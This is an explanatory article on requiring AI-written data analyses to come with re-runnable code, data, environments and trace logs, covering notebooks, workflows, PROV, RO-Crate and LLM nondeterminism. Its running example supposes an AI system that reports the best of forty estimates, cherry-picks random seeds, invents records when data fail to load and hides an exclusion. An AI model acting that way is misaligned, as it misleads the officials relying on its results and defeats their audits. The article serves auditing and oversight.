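# Requiring AI-Generated Analyses to Come With Code and Records That Auditors Can Re-run

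## What executable provenance is and what an auditor would use it for

Executable provenance is a record of a data analysis complete enough for another party to run it and reproduce the result. It consists of the code, the data or a reference to the data, the software environment and the history of the runs. The idea comes from computational science, where some researchers have argued since the early 1990s that an article should come with the code behind it. AI systems now write analyses, and people act on the results. One proposal is that each one should come with a record that an auditor can re-run.

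In an invented example, an employment ministry asks an AI system whether a training scheme for job-seekers works. The system analyses the ministry's files and finds that 54.2% of participants had a job a year later, compared with 51.1% of similar non-participants. It reports that the scheme raised employment by 3.1 percentage points.

If the ministry receives only the report, an official can check the subtraction and ask whether the comparison is sensible, but she cannot tell whether the system computed the 54.2%, miscopied it or made it up.

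If she also has the code, she can read how the system calculated the figure. She finds a line that removes everyone who left the course early, a step missing from the report, but she can't tell from reading the code how much this changes the figure.

With the data and the environment (the operating system, programming language and package versions in which the code ran), she can run the analysis herself, and she gets 3.1 points. Then she deletes the line and runs the analysis again. Of the 10,000 people who enrolled, 2,000 had left early, and only 45% of those had a job a year later. Including them lowers the participants' employment rate to 52.4% and the effect to 1.3 points.

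Finally, the ministry might receive the trace log, a time-ordered record of the system's prompts, actions, code runs and results, including abandoned ones. The auditor may learn from it that 3.1 was the largest of forty estimates.

### Terms

Provenance is a record of which data, steps, software and agents produced an output. W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013), the guide to a web standard for such records, describes their purpose as judging the output's quality, reliability or trustworthiness. A footnote that names the ministry's data file and the statistical package is provenance, but it is not executable because it contains nothing an auditor can run.

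An audit is a check by someone other than the producer who is free to report what they find, so an AI system that re-runs its own code has not been audited. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, such as writing, running and revising code. Agents and people can both write an analysis as a workflow or a notebook. A workflow is a set of explicit steps with declared inputs and outputs, such as cleaning the records, building the comparison group and estimating the effect. A notebook is a single document that holds prose, runnable code and the code's results.

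When the official runs the original code on the original data and gets 3.1, she has shown that the result is computationally reproducible. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a US committee report, defines this as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. A finding is robust if it holds under other reasonable analyses of the same data. To test this, she might compare participants with people on the scheme's waiting list and see whether the effect is still near 3 points. Testing replicability requires new data, such as next year's intake.

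Researchers have often mixed these words up. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, adopted nearly the opposite usage in 2016, as the National Academies point out. The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit, admits in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that some of its own "Reproducibility projects" had in fact collected new data.

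In practice, reproducibility, robustness and replicability are only modestly correlated, according to the Center for Open Science's 2026 summary of SCORE, a programme that evaluated 3,900 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. About a third of independent re-analyses came within a narrow tolerance of the original effect, although most reached the same qualitative conclusion. About half of the claims replicated in new data, and the typical effect shrank by more than half. So a ministry that has reproduced the 3.1 has learned rather little about whether another analyst, or data from another year, would give the same figure.

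### The five audit questions

An auditor who holds the full record can try to answer five questions:

1. Does the code give the number?
2. Does the code carry out the method described in the text?
3. Is the method sound?
4. Was the result selected from many?
5. Are the data and the record authentic?

Computational reproducibility means only that the code produces the reported number. Even if the official gets 3.1 on every run, the analysis can still fail on any of the other counts.

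The removal of the early leavers is an example of code that does not match the report. Re-running the code does not reveal the mismatch, because the same line removes them every time. Someone has to compare the code with the report to find it.

Now suppose the code and text agree, but people chose whether to enrol, and those who did were already keener to find work. Part of the 3.1 points then comes from who signed up rather than from what the course taught them. The method is unsound even though the code has no mistakes. An auditor could suspect this from the report alone if it describes the comparison accurately. With the data, she can try a better comparison and estimate how much of the effect remains.

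Selective reporting is harder to detect, because a notebook that contains only the reported version doesn't show the others the agent tried. Suppose the agent tried four follow-up dates, five comparison groups and two definitions of employment, then reported the most favourable of the 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 versions. If the scheme had no effect and each version had the usual 5% chance of a false positive, two of the 40 would look significant on average. If the versions were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Because they share data, the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

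Finally, the agent may have failed to open the employment register, generated a file of invented records so that its code would run, and never replaced them with the real ones. The code then calculates 3.1 from the invented records. To catch this, the auditor needs something from outside the package, such as the ministry's own copy of the register.

The National Academies pose four broader questions about any scientific result: whether others can check it, whether the data and analysis support it, whether it turns up again in the same setting, and whether it turns up in others. Executable provenance helps answer the first two questions, but the last two require a new study.

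### From literate programming to notebooks

Keeping explanation and code in one file began as a way to write better software. In 1984, Donald Knuth's *Literate Programming* proposed that programmers should concentrate on explaining to people what they want a computer to do. In his WEB system, a program called WEAVE turned a single source file into a typeset document for people, and another called TANGLE extracted the code for the machine. Because both came from the same file, the documentation and the program stayed consistent.

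Jon Claerbout, a geophysicist at Stanford, promoted a similar discipline for research results. From 1990 his group worked towards books on CD-ROM in which a reader could erase a figure and rebuild it with the original code. In *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, Buckheit and Donoho (1995) summarized his view in the slogan that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship itself is the complete software environment and the instructions that generated the figures. They released their own environment, more than 700 files, so that others could regenerate the figures in their articles.

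Their reasons came mostly from embarrassing experiences. After one eighteen-hour day they had a few hundred printed sheets and could not tell which figures matched the settings described in the paper. In another of their stories, a composite of two real incidents, an author left the parameters out of an article because he had forgotten them. In the story most relevant to auditing, a student keeps telling a professor that an idea doesn't work. The problem may be the idea, the student's code, the parameters, or the way he displays the results. The professor cannot find out which by talking to him and has to get into the computing environment the student built. A ministry that has only an AI system's report is in much the same position.

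Friedrich Leisch's *Sweave, Part I* (2002) applied Knuth's idea to statistical reports. Sweave is a tool for R, a statistical programming language. The writer embeds pieces of R code in a document, and Sweave runs them in order and replaces them with the resulting tables, plots and numbers. Leisch's worked example is a short report on the heart and body weights of 144 cats. The number 144 in the text comes from an expression that counts the rows of the data, so it changes if the data do. In a ministry report written this way, an expression would also produce the "3.1", making a wrongly copied figure much less likely.

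Peng (2025), in *Tooling for Reproducible Research*, traces the development of Sweave and its successors knitr and Quarto, which let authors write in Markdown, a simpler markup language. Notebooks developed in parallel, through mathematics software and Python. Kluyver, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2016), in *Jupyter Notebooks*, describe an open-source version that grew out of a Python project called IPython and by then worked with more than 50 language backends. Users can edit and run its code one cell at a time, and each cell's output appears beneath it and stays in the file. They argue that prose is less precise than code, and that code supplied separately can stop matching the text. In one of their examples, researchers from the LIGO experiment posted a notebook showing how to filter their data to reveal a gravitational wave, and other people soon put it online in a form that anyone could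 run without installing anything.

### The proposal and the main doubt

The proposal would require more of AI-written research than a notebook, which holds only what its author left in it. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, built an agent system that investigates a question over many rounds and saves a checkpoint of every action. They want each claim to be traceable to the analyses behind it, each result reproducible from stored files, and consequential assumptions open to challenge. They argue that a final report or one large notebook does not by itself show which negative results redirected the work, or whether a late claim rests on an early mistake. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, propose that journals and conferences require trace logs and code with AI-generated research.

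The case is in one respect stronger for AI systems than it was for people, because the records take less effort to keep. Claerbout claimed that his method took little effort beyond learning to file one's work systematically, but Buckheit and Donoho replied that this "grossly understates" what it demands. An agent works through commands and files that other software can capture automatically. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, lists user queries, documents, tool outputs, messages between agents and intermediate claims among the things a trace can contain. For the training scheme, the trace would include the forty versions and the failed attempt to open the register. But Buckheit and Donoho expected part of the benefit to come from the effort itself, because people who prepare their work for inspection are less prone to sloppiness and self-delusion. It isn't obvious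 that automatic capture has the same effect on an agent.

The main doubt is that a complete record can still go unread or mislead its reader. Peng points out that even a poor analysis can be reproducible. His extreme example is a 2006 paper by Anil Potti and colleagues on predicting how patients respond to chemotherapy. Two statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, could reproduce the published results only by deliberately introducing numerous errors, and they estimated that the work took more than 1,000 person-hours. Peng remarks that full reproducibility would only have reduced the time needed to produce an incorrect result. This seems to understate the value of reproducibility a little, since Baggerly and Coombes could have read the errors in the original code instead of guessing at them. But they arguably spent much of their time working out what the results should have been, which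 the code would not have shown.

Peng would also like to see the analyses that a researcher ran and then dropped, but he expects that a record of every step would overwhelm readers. Some evidence on this comes from Queen and colleagues, who generated a paper from one of their system's runs, inserted errors that misrepresented the results, and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and only 1 of the 21 problems they reported matched an inserted error. Four others also had the checkpoints and an "audit agent", an AI system that searches the record and answers questions about it, and 14 of the 33 problems they reported matched. The experiment had only eight reviewers, and it cannot separate the effect of the fuller record from that of the audit agent. AI auditors can miss errors too. In a related test on another system's records, only 3 of 6 noticed that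 someone had raised a data-coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. The record contained the true value, but the relevant summary only pointed to the file that held it.

A record can also be false. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes traces that a system only logs from tamper-evident ones, where later changes can be detected, and attested ones, where something outside the system confirms the content. The descriptions that the survey reviewed did not establish either of the stronger guarantees. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for cases where the agent writes its own account. Three separate monitors record its tool calls, shell commands and file changes, and a program outside the agent's control compares these records with the agent's account and scores how well they agree. This could expose a command that the agent left out, but it is less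 useful for checking the agent's reasons. If the agent writes in its log that it removed the early leavers because of "incomplete records", the monitors can confirm the removal but not the reason.

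## How notebooks, workflow records and provenance standards capture an analysis

A full record of the training-scheme analysis would have several parts. A notebook keeps the code next to its results, a workflow specifies the steps and their order, and a provenance graph links each result to the data it came from. Lockfiles and containers preserve the software. For AI agents, newer tools also record the prompts and model calls. Each part leaves something out, so an auditor will usually want more than one.

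### Notebooks and hidden state

The cells of a notebook share one memory. Any cell can read or overwrite a variable that another cell created, and the user can run the cells in any order. Suppose the AI system calculates the participants' employment rate in three cells:

```
Cell A    people = pd.read_csv("participants.csv")
Cell B    people = people[people.completed]
Cell C    people.employed.mean()
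```

Cell A loads the 10,000 people who enrolled, cell B keeps the 8,000 who finished the course, and cell C calculates the share who had a job a year later. If the system runs them in the order A, B, C, cell C shows 54.2%. If it runs them in the order A, C, B, cell C shows 52.4%, because the 2,000 people who didn't finish are still in memory when it runs. The code on the page is the same both times. Programmers call the unseen contents of memory hidden state.

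Deleting a cell causes a worse version of the problem. If the system runs all three cells and then deletes cell B, the notebook still displays 54.2%, but the remaining code gives 52.4%. An auditor who re-runs the notebook will see the mismatch, but the filter that caused it is no longer in the file.

Jupyter, the notebook software that grew out of IPython, prints a number beside each cell to show the order in which the cells last ran. *Notebook Archaeology* (Koop, 2021) used these numbers to infer how people had run 58,276 notebooks from GitHub, a code-sharing site. Only 30% had consecutive numbers from top to bottom. The numbers are rather poor evidence, because they restart from one in each session and Jupyter overwrites a cell's number whenever the cell runs again. Koop could still work out a minimum number of cell runs for each notebook. In a quarter of the notebooks, the cells in the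 saved file accounted for at most 15% of those runs. The rest were repeats, earlier versions of cells, or cells that the author later deleted. IPython logs all the code it runs, but it keeps the log in a database on the user's computer, so the log isn't included when the notebook is shared.

Even running a notebook cell twice can corrupt a result. *FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scientist who multiplies air-quality readings by 1.8 to correct a badly calibrated sensor. She then changes the factor to 1.85 and runs the cell again. Because the cell overwrites the readings, the second correction applies on top of the first, leaving them at 1.8 × 1.85 = 3.33 times their raw values. The plot now shows unhealthy air, and re-running the plot doesn't fix it.

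FlowBook is a Jupyter add-on that prevents this by tracking which variables and table columns each cell reads and writes. It blocks a cell that overwrites anything read by that cell or a cell above it. It also marks a result as stale when its inputs may have changed. In the employment example, it would block cell B, which both reads and overwrites `people`. The analyst can fix this by storing the filtered table under a new name, such as `completers`, and using that name in cell C. Running C too early then produces an error instead of a plausible 52.4%.

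In 61 real notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, FlowBook flagged 203 cells. For 62% of them, re-running cells changed a visible result, and only 5% were false alarms. An AI agent repaired all 203 without human help, and the checks added a median of 26 milliseconds per cell. So an AI system that writes notebooks could probably avoid most hidden state with very little extra time or human effort, if required to.

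Other notebook systems try to solve this problem by automatically re-running the cells that depend on an edited cell. Lu, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Reactive Notebooks Fail to React?*, tested three of these systems and found gaps in each. Marimo and Observable don't track changes that one cell makes to data defined in another. IPyflow tries to track them but missed some. In one test, the researchers added a cell with a function that deletes rows from a table, and IPyflow did not re-run the later cells that used the table. If an agent dropped the early leavers this way, the notebook would still show the old employment rate. None of the three tracks changes to files.

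Clearing the memory and running everything from the top was the only method that handled every edit to the real notebooks correctly. An auditor should do this anyway, although it can take hours if the notebook trains a model or loads a very large dataset.

If the notebook passes, the auditor knows that the code produces the number. A notebook is also the easiest place to check whether the code does what the text describes, because the two are next to each other. If a paragraph describes "all participants" and the next cell removes the early leavers, she can easily see the mismatch. She can judge the method from the code and test it by editing a cell. But the notebook won't help her detect selective reporting if the agent deleted the other 39 versions, and it doesn't show where `participants.csv` came from.

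### Workflows and dependency graphs

A workflow system avoids this kind of hidden state by making the steps communicate through files. The author declares which files each step reads and which it writes:

```
clean       participants.csv, register.csv   ->   people.csv
match       people.csv, jobseekers.csv       ->   comparison.csv
estimate    people.csv, comparison.csv       ->   effect.csv
```

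Workflow software such as Snakemake turns these declarations into a dependency graph. The `estimate` step needs `comparison.csv` from `match`, and `match` needs `people.csv` from `clean`. The software therefore runs `clean`, `match` and `estimate` in that order, wherever the agent wrote them in the file. If two steps don't need each other's output, it can run them in either order or at the same time. If the ministry corrects `jobseekers.csv`, the software can re-run only `match` and `estimate`.

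This list is only a plan. Leo, Crusoe and colleagues (2023), in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate*, call the plan prospective provenance and distinguish it from retrospective provenance, which covers what happened in a particular run: the parameter values, files, tools, time taken and whether the run succeeded. If `clean` crashed on the employment register and the agent finished the job by other means, the plan would look the same, and only a record of the run could reveal the crash.

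With both, an auditor can check that the code produces the number. She can also test the method more easily than in a notebook, for instance by replacing `match` with a step that uses people on the scheme's waiting list and re-running `estimate`. Workflows are less helpful for comparing the code with the text, because they declare each step's inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. The `clean` step turns two files into one whether or not it drops 2,000 people, so she still has to read its code. A step may also read an undeclared file, unless the software isolates the step from the rest of the computer.

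Workflows are better at recording a settled analysis than an agent's search for one. An agent often chooses its next step after seeing the result of the last, so it has no plan to declare in advance. It can write up its final analysis as a workflow, but that workflow will omit the earlier estimates, perhaps forty of them, that led to it.

### The W3C PROV model

Workflow systems can log their runs in different formats, which is inconvenient for an auditor who has to read several of them. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) offers a common vocabulary with three basic types:

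- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a table or an estimate.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities, such as cleaning data.
- An agent is something that bears responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

The model connects these with relations, named in the past tense because they describe what has already happened. An activity `used` an entity if it began using it. An entity `wasGeneratedBy` an activity that finished producing it. An entity `wasDerivedFrom` an earlier one if it is a transformation or update of the earlier one, or was built from it.

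In PROV's own notation, with the comparison group left out for brevity, the employment estimate looks like this:

```
entity(participants)
entity(register)
entity(people)
entity(effect)
activity(cleaning)
activity(estimating)
agent(ai_system, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(ministry, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])

used(cleaning, participants)
used(cleaning, register)
wasGeneratedBy(people, cleaning)
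wasDerivedFrom(people, participants)
wasDerivedFrom(people, register)

used(estimating, people)
wasGeneratedBy(effect, estimating)
wasDerivedFrom(effect, people)

wasAssociatedWith(estimating, ai_system)
actedOnBehalfOf(ai_system, ministry)
```

An auditor would read the graph backwards from `effect`, which the estimating activity generated using `people`. The cleaning activity generated `people` using the participants' file and the register. The last two lines assign responsibility by recording that the AI system did the estimating on behalf of the ministry.

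The words "fixed aspects" matter because files change. If the ministry corrects the register in June, the versions before and after the correction are two different entities, and the graph should identify the one the analysis used.

Derivation is the hardest relation to record. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. Painting used the paint and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from that paint. Similarly, the AI system's code might read the register, hit an error and fill the employment column with invented values. Both `used(cleaning, register)` and `wasGeneratedBy(people, cleaning)` would be true, but `wasDerivedFrom(people, register)` would be false for the employment column. Software that only tracks which files are read and written can't detect this. The standard gives no method for deciding whether a derivation exists,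 so whoever writes the record has to decide.

W3C's PROV standard provides a way to record who wrote a provenance record. A set of PROV statements can form a bundle, which is itself an entity and so can have its own provenance. The ministry might compare a bundle that the AI system wrote with one that the ministry's own server produced. A bundle's provenance identifies its supposed source, but doesn't prove that its contents are true.

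A PROV graph contains nothing to run, so the official can't use it alone to confirm that the code produces the number. It is more useful for questions that a notebook handles badly. It identifies the files she should compare with the ministry's own copies to check whether the data are authentic. If it covers every run, she will also find that the report used only one of forty estimates.

### Packaging the graph and the files with RO-Crate

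PROV describes an analysis but doesn't bundle the description with the files. Developers have also extended PROV for workflows in ways that are not directly compatible, and Leo and colleagues point out that typically only one workflow system supports each extension. They build instead on RO-Crate, short for Research Object Crate. In its simplest form, this is a folder with a metadata file at the top level that describes the contents and how they relate to each other. The metadata file is in JSON-LD, a text format that both people and programs can read. One entry for the ministry's analysis might be:

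```
{
  "@id": "#estimating",
  "@type": "CreateAction",
  "instrument": {"@id": "estimate.py"},
  "object": [{"@id": "people.csv"}, {"@id": "comparison.csv"}],
  "result": {"@id": "effect.csv"},
  "agent": {"@id": "#ministry"}
}
```

This holds much the same information as the PROV graph. The action corresponds to PROV's activity, `object` lists what it used, `result` lists what it generated and `instrument` identifies the program. But `estimate.py` and the data files can be stored in the same folder as their description. The official can open them and, if the crate also specifies the software environment, run the script.

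Leo and colleagues define three sets of conventions, which they call profiles, for recording runs:

- A Process Run Crate describes one or more programs that contributed to a result, even if nobody wrote a workflow.
- A Workflow Run Crate describes the run of a predefined workflow as a single unit, with its inputs and outputs.
- A Provenance Run Crate adds the individual steps and the files that pass between them.

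A Workflow Run Crate may show only that `participants.csv` went in and `effect.csv` came out. A Provenance Run Crate would also cover `people.csv`, so the official could count its rows and find 8,000 people instead of 10,000.

The Process Run Crate is probably the best fit for an AI agent that issues one command at a time. Leo and colleagues give the example of a user who extracts the first ten lines of a file with one command and sorts them with another. The two actions form an "implicit workflow" because the second uses the output of the first as its input.

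A crate that includes the code, the data and the environment lets an auditor check that the code gives the number, and then compare the code with the text. She can also compare the checksum of the crate's `register.csv`, a short string that a program computes from the file's contents, with the checksum of the ministry's own copy. A match shows that the crate's file is genuine, but not that `clean` used it properly.

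However, the designers kept the number of mandatory items small so that more workflow systems would adopt the format, and six had done so by the time of publication. A valid crate can therefore contain little information, and a rule that only asked for "an RO-Crate" might not give the ministry much to examine. RO-Crate's *Provenance Run Crate* specification also advises leaving out the actions for steps that a workflow skipped. The format doesn't require anyone to include the 39 analyses that the report doesn't mention, either.

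### Lockfiles, containers and the SEED advice

Even complete code can give a different answer on another computer. Suppose a new version of the package that builds the comparison group breaks ties between equally similar job-seekers differently. The ministry's unedited code would then select different people and give 2.8 points instead of 3.1.

A lockfile guards against this by listing the exact version of every package, so that others can install the same ones. Tools such as renv create one for R, and `pip freeze` does a similar job for Python. A container also packs the operating system and system libraries with the code into a single image that runs on other machines. Researchers often provide neither. In *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025) looked at 296 R projects on OSF, a site where researchers share their materials. Only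 264 were still retrievable, and 98.8% lacked a formal description of the packages they needed.

Lockfiles and containers help an auditor check whether the code produces the number, but they help little with the other four questions. A container preserves mistakes in the code along with everything else. It also can't hold a language model that runs on another company's servers. If `clean` uses such a model to sort job titles into occupations, the results may vary from one run to the next.

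Reiss, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *Improving computational reproducibility in the social sciences*, combine these tools with more ordinary advice. They think that reproduction often fails because of routine omissions, such as a step that someone did by hand or a data file that nobody labelled, and they offer four recommendations, abbreviated to SEED:

- Script every step from the raw data to the final results, with a single file that runs them all in order. Set random seeds and keep the raw data unchanged in a separate folder.
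- Encapsulate the environment in a lockfile, or in a container if the project is complex. Use file paths that work on other machines, and test the analysis on one.
- Explain how to obtain the data and run the code in a README file. Define each variable, note the reasons for exclusions and mark which code produces which table.
- Deposit the data, code and documentation in a repository that gives them a permanent identifier.

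If the agent had been required to give a reason for every exclusion, a comment above the filter would have led the official straight to the early leavers. A ministry can hardly publish its employment register. For confidential data like this, Reiss and colleagues recommend arranging a verifier's access when the project is designed, perhaps through a secure facility where analysts can run code with little or no access to the underlying records. They add that confidentiality almost never justifies withholding the code.

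Fixing the random seed makes a program draw the same "random" numbers every time, so an analysis that samples its comparison group at random will give the same result, 3.1, on every run. But this doesn't show that 3.1 is typical of other seeds. The agent could have tried twenty seeds and kept the one with the most favourable result, and the package would still reproduce that result exactly.

The recommendations rest mostly on their authors' experience of checking reproducibility, although they also cite a study of more than 1,000 such checks in which poor documentation was the most common obstacle. They suggest that AI systems could draft README files and look for undeclared packages or file paths that work on only one machine. They describe their early experience with this as promising but note that systematic evidence is lacking.

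### Prompts and model calls in PROV-AGENT

The records described so far can show the official the line that removes the early leavers, but not how it got there. If an AI system wrote the line, she may want to see the prompt it was responding to. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend PROV to cover this. They treat each call to a model as an activity, which uses a prompt and a model and generates a response. They treat each use of a tool as another activity, which one or more model calls may have informed. For the training scheme, the additions to the graph would look roughly like this:

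```
used(model_call, prompt)
used(model_call, model)
wasGeneratedBy(response, model_call)
wasAttributedTo(response, ai_system)
wasInformedBy(cleaning, model_call)
```

The official can now trace the estimate back to the cleaning step, and then to the model call behind that step. She might discover that the model was prompted for "people who took the course" but included only those who finished it. The entry for the model includes its name, provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how much its answers vary.

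To capture all this, a developer adds a short marker to each tool's code and sends model calls through a wrapper that copies each prompt and response. A tool the developer forgot to mark, or a call that bypasses the wrapper, may be missing from the graph.

Souza and colleagues tried the system on a workflow that imitates one under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which a 3D printer builds metal parts layer by layer. At each layer, OpenAI's GPT-4o chooses among control options that a physics model has scored. Each choice feeds into the next, so one mistake could affect the rest of the part. The researchers showed how to follow the graph to answer five example questions, such as which prompt and response led to a surprising decision, and which later results a faulty one had affected.

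This shows that the graph can hold the answers. It is much weaker evidence that the graph helps people find errors, because the evaluation did not measure how many errors users found or how accurate the answers were. The questions about mistakes also start from a decision that somebody has already identified as wrong, whereas the official is looking at a 3.1 that seems reasonable.

In *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025), Souza's group describes an assistant that answers ordinary-language questions about records like these. The record for a single chemistry task contains its inputs and outputs, start and end times, the name of the computer and the load on its processor. A large workflow produces far too many records for a language model to read at once, so the assistant works from a summary of the available fields and writes a database query. Without learning a query language,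 the official could ask which step reduced the number of people, but she would rely on the assistant to translate her question correctly.

A graph of what influenced a decision also doesn't show whether the decision was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes the two, since a tool's output can affect what an agent does without supporting it. For example, the agent might have dropped the early leavers after reading a guide to evaluating training schemes. The graph would connect the guide to the decision, but the official would have to read the guide to find out whether it recommends dropping them. The survey catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets related to agent records and found none that tests the complete chain of provenance.

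PROV-AGENT may help an auditor most in detecting selective reporting and invented data, provided the software captures every run. The prompts can also help her understand why the code departs from the text. She would still have to judge the method herself, and she can't re-run the analysis from the graph alone.

### Linking each number to its code

A reader of the ministry's report has to trace the 3.1 in its text back to the code that produced it. With *PROV-AGENT*, the reader does this through a database. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, data-to-paper, that puts the trail in the document itself. The system guides language models through 17 steps, from exploring a dataset to writing a paper, and can make every number in the results section a link.

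The system first labels every number in the outputs it shows to the model. The model must then link each number it writes to the matching label. A separate program, which follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model, checks that every number has a link and matches the labelled value. If a number isn't in the output, the model must supply a formula and an explanation. For the training scheme, it would write 54.2 − 51.1, "difference in employment rates", and the system would calculate the 3.1 and list the formula in an appendix. A reader who clicks on the 3.1 goes to the formula, then to the table with the two percentages, then to the output file behind the table, and finally to the lines of code that created the file. If the model marks a value as unknown, the system abandons the whole run.

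This should make it much harder for a model to invent or miscopy a number, but the check does not cover the words around it. The report could wrongly describe 54.2% as the employment rate of everyone who enrolled, and all the links would still pass.

The mistakes that Ifargan and colleagues found suggest that this gap matters. They checked ten papers in which the system had chosen its own research questions about two public datasets. The tables matched the output in all ten, and eight papers had only minor flaws. Of the other two, one misinterpreted a correct analysis and one rested on a faulty analysis. Checking the links would probably not have caught either problem.

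The system made more errors on harder tasks. When the researchers asked it to repeat a published comparison of several models for predicting how deep to place a child's breathing tube, 90% of the runs contained errors. With fewer models to compare, the error rate fell to 10–20%. In three further runs of the full task, a person added two or three one-sentence comments, and all three papers were accurate. The system used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these error rates are a poor guide to current models. The researchers also produced most of the papers before they added the links, and did not test whether the links help readers find mistakes.

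The links mainly save an auditor time by taking her from a claim to the code, where she can check whether the code gives the number and does what the text says. The text may not match the code. Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found in *CodeScientist* that the papers their own AI research system wrote could differ strongly from what its code did.

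## What can be replayed and trusted when a language model took part

A language model can write the code for an analysis, or it can make a judgement as one of the steps. In the training-scheme example, the AI system wrote a script that calculates the 3.1 points. The official can run that script without the model and get 3.1 every time, just as if a person had written it. A new script from the model might treat the early leavers differently, but she doesn't need a new script to audit the old one.

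Now suppose the ministry has no employment register, only a caseworker's note on each of the 10,000 people who enrolled. The system sends each note to a model, which labels it "employed" or "not employed". 52.4% come out as employed, which gives the same 1.3-point effect as before. No script contains the rule the model applied, so to run this step again, the official has to call the model another 10,000 times, and some of the labels may change. If 100 labels changed in the same direction, the effect would move by one point.

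### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It gives every possible token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature *T*:

```
probability of token i  =  exp(z_i / T)  /  sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j / T)
```

If the only two candidates are "employed" with a score of 2 and "not employed" with a score of 1, the software picks "employed" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the candidate with the highest score. An analyst can therefore remove this source of variation by setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed.

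A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the US AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which the company sent an open model one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

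The cause is rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because it has rounded the 0.1 away. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. So the order of the additions in a long sum slightly affects the result. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch on a graphics processor (GPU), and the software divides up the sums differently depending on the batch size. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a user can't control how many other people are using the server.

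These differences are usually too small to change the top-scoring token. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Each token influences the ones after it, so the answers then drifted further apart. A one-word label should be much less likely to change than a long report, because it changes only if the top two candidates are almost tied. A model that writes out its reasoning before each label probably loses much of this stability. *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) reports that labels tend to be least stable when the data don't suit the task or the categories are poorly defined. A note that reads "starting a trial shift on Monday" might well get a different label on a second run.

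The provider may also change the model or the way it runs without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes in 189 hosted models from 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Batching makes these probabilities fluctuate, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in the averages. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 models, but none in OpenAI's 19. No provider confirmed any of these changes, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with public weights, where users might expect more stability.

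*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gives an example of how this can affect a finding. Models read a startup pitch and decided how much to invest, while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini sent the same 5,400 prompts to the same dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and was 0.38 five weeks after that. A joint test of nine such effects showed that the overall pattern had changed, but none of the nine changes was individually significant under the stricter of two tests. The evidence is also weaker because Facchini had not saved the server's report of which model answered in 2025.

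### Making the model deterministic

Software can remove the batching effect by adding numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This batch-invariant approach was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test of 1,000 requests. The slowdown can be larger when users share a server. In a test that *LLM-42* (2026) describes, one request in a group of 11 required a deterministic answer, and the whole group's output fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reports that controlling the shape of the batches instead produces 15–324% more output than the batch-invariant approach.

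Widely used "deterministic" modes don't control everything that can vary. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models. The tests changed the batch, split the prompt into pieces of different sizes, reused saved calculations, and compared generating a text with reading it in. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs failed some comparisons of every kind, and vLLM failed all 90 that split the prompt differently. A comparison passed only if every bit of the scores matched, so many of these failures might not have changed a label.

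Their own program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It comes with a computer-checked proof that, for a fixed model and set-up, the scores depend only on the text so far. It generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than either program's normal mode. A ministry that runs an open model on its own computers could therefore make its labels exactly repeatable with a moderate loss of speed. If it uses a hosted model, it depends on the provider to do this.

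### Stored responses, pinned versions, tolerances and samples

The simplest remedy is to save every response. The official can then calculate the 52.4% from the stored labels without calling the model, and compare any label with its note. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends archiving raw outputs for this reason. It also recommends recording the model version, settings and date.

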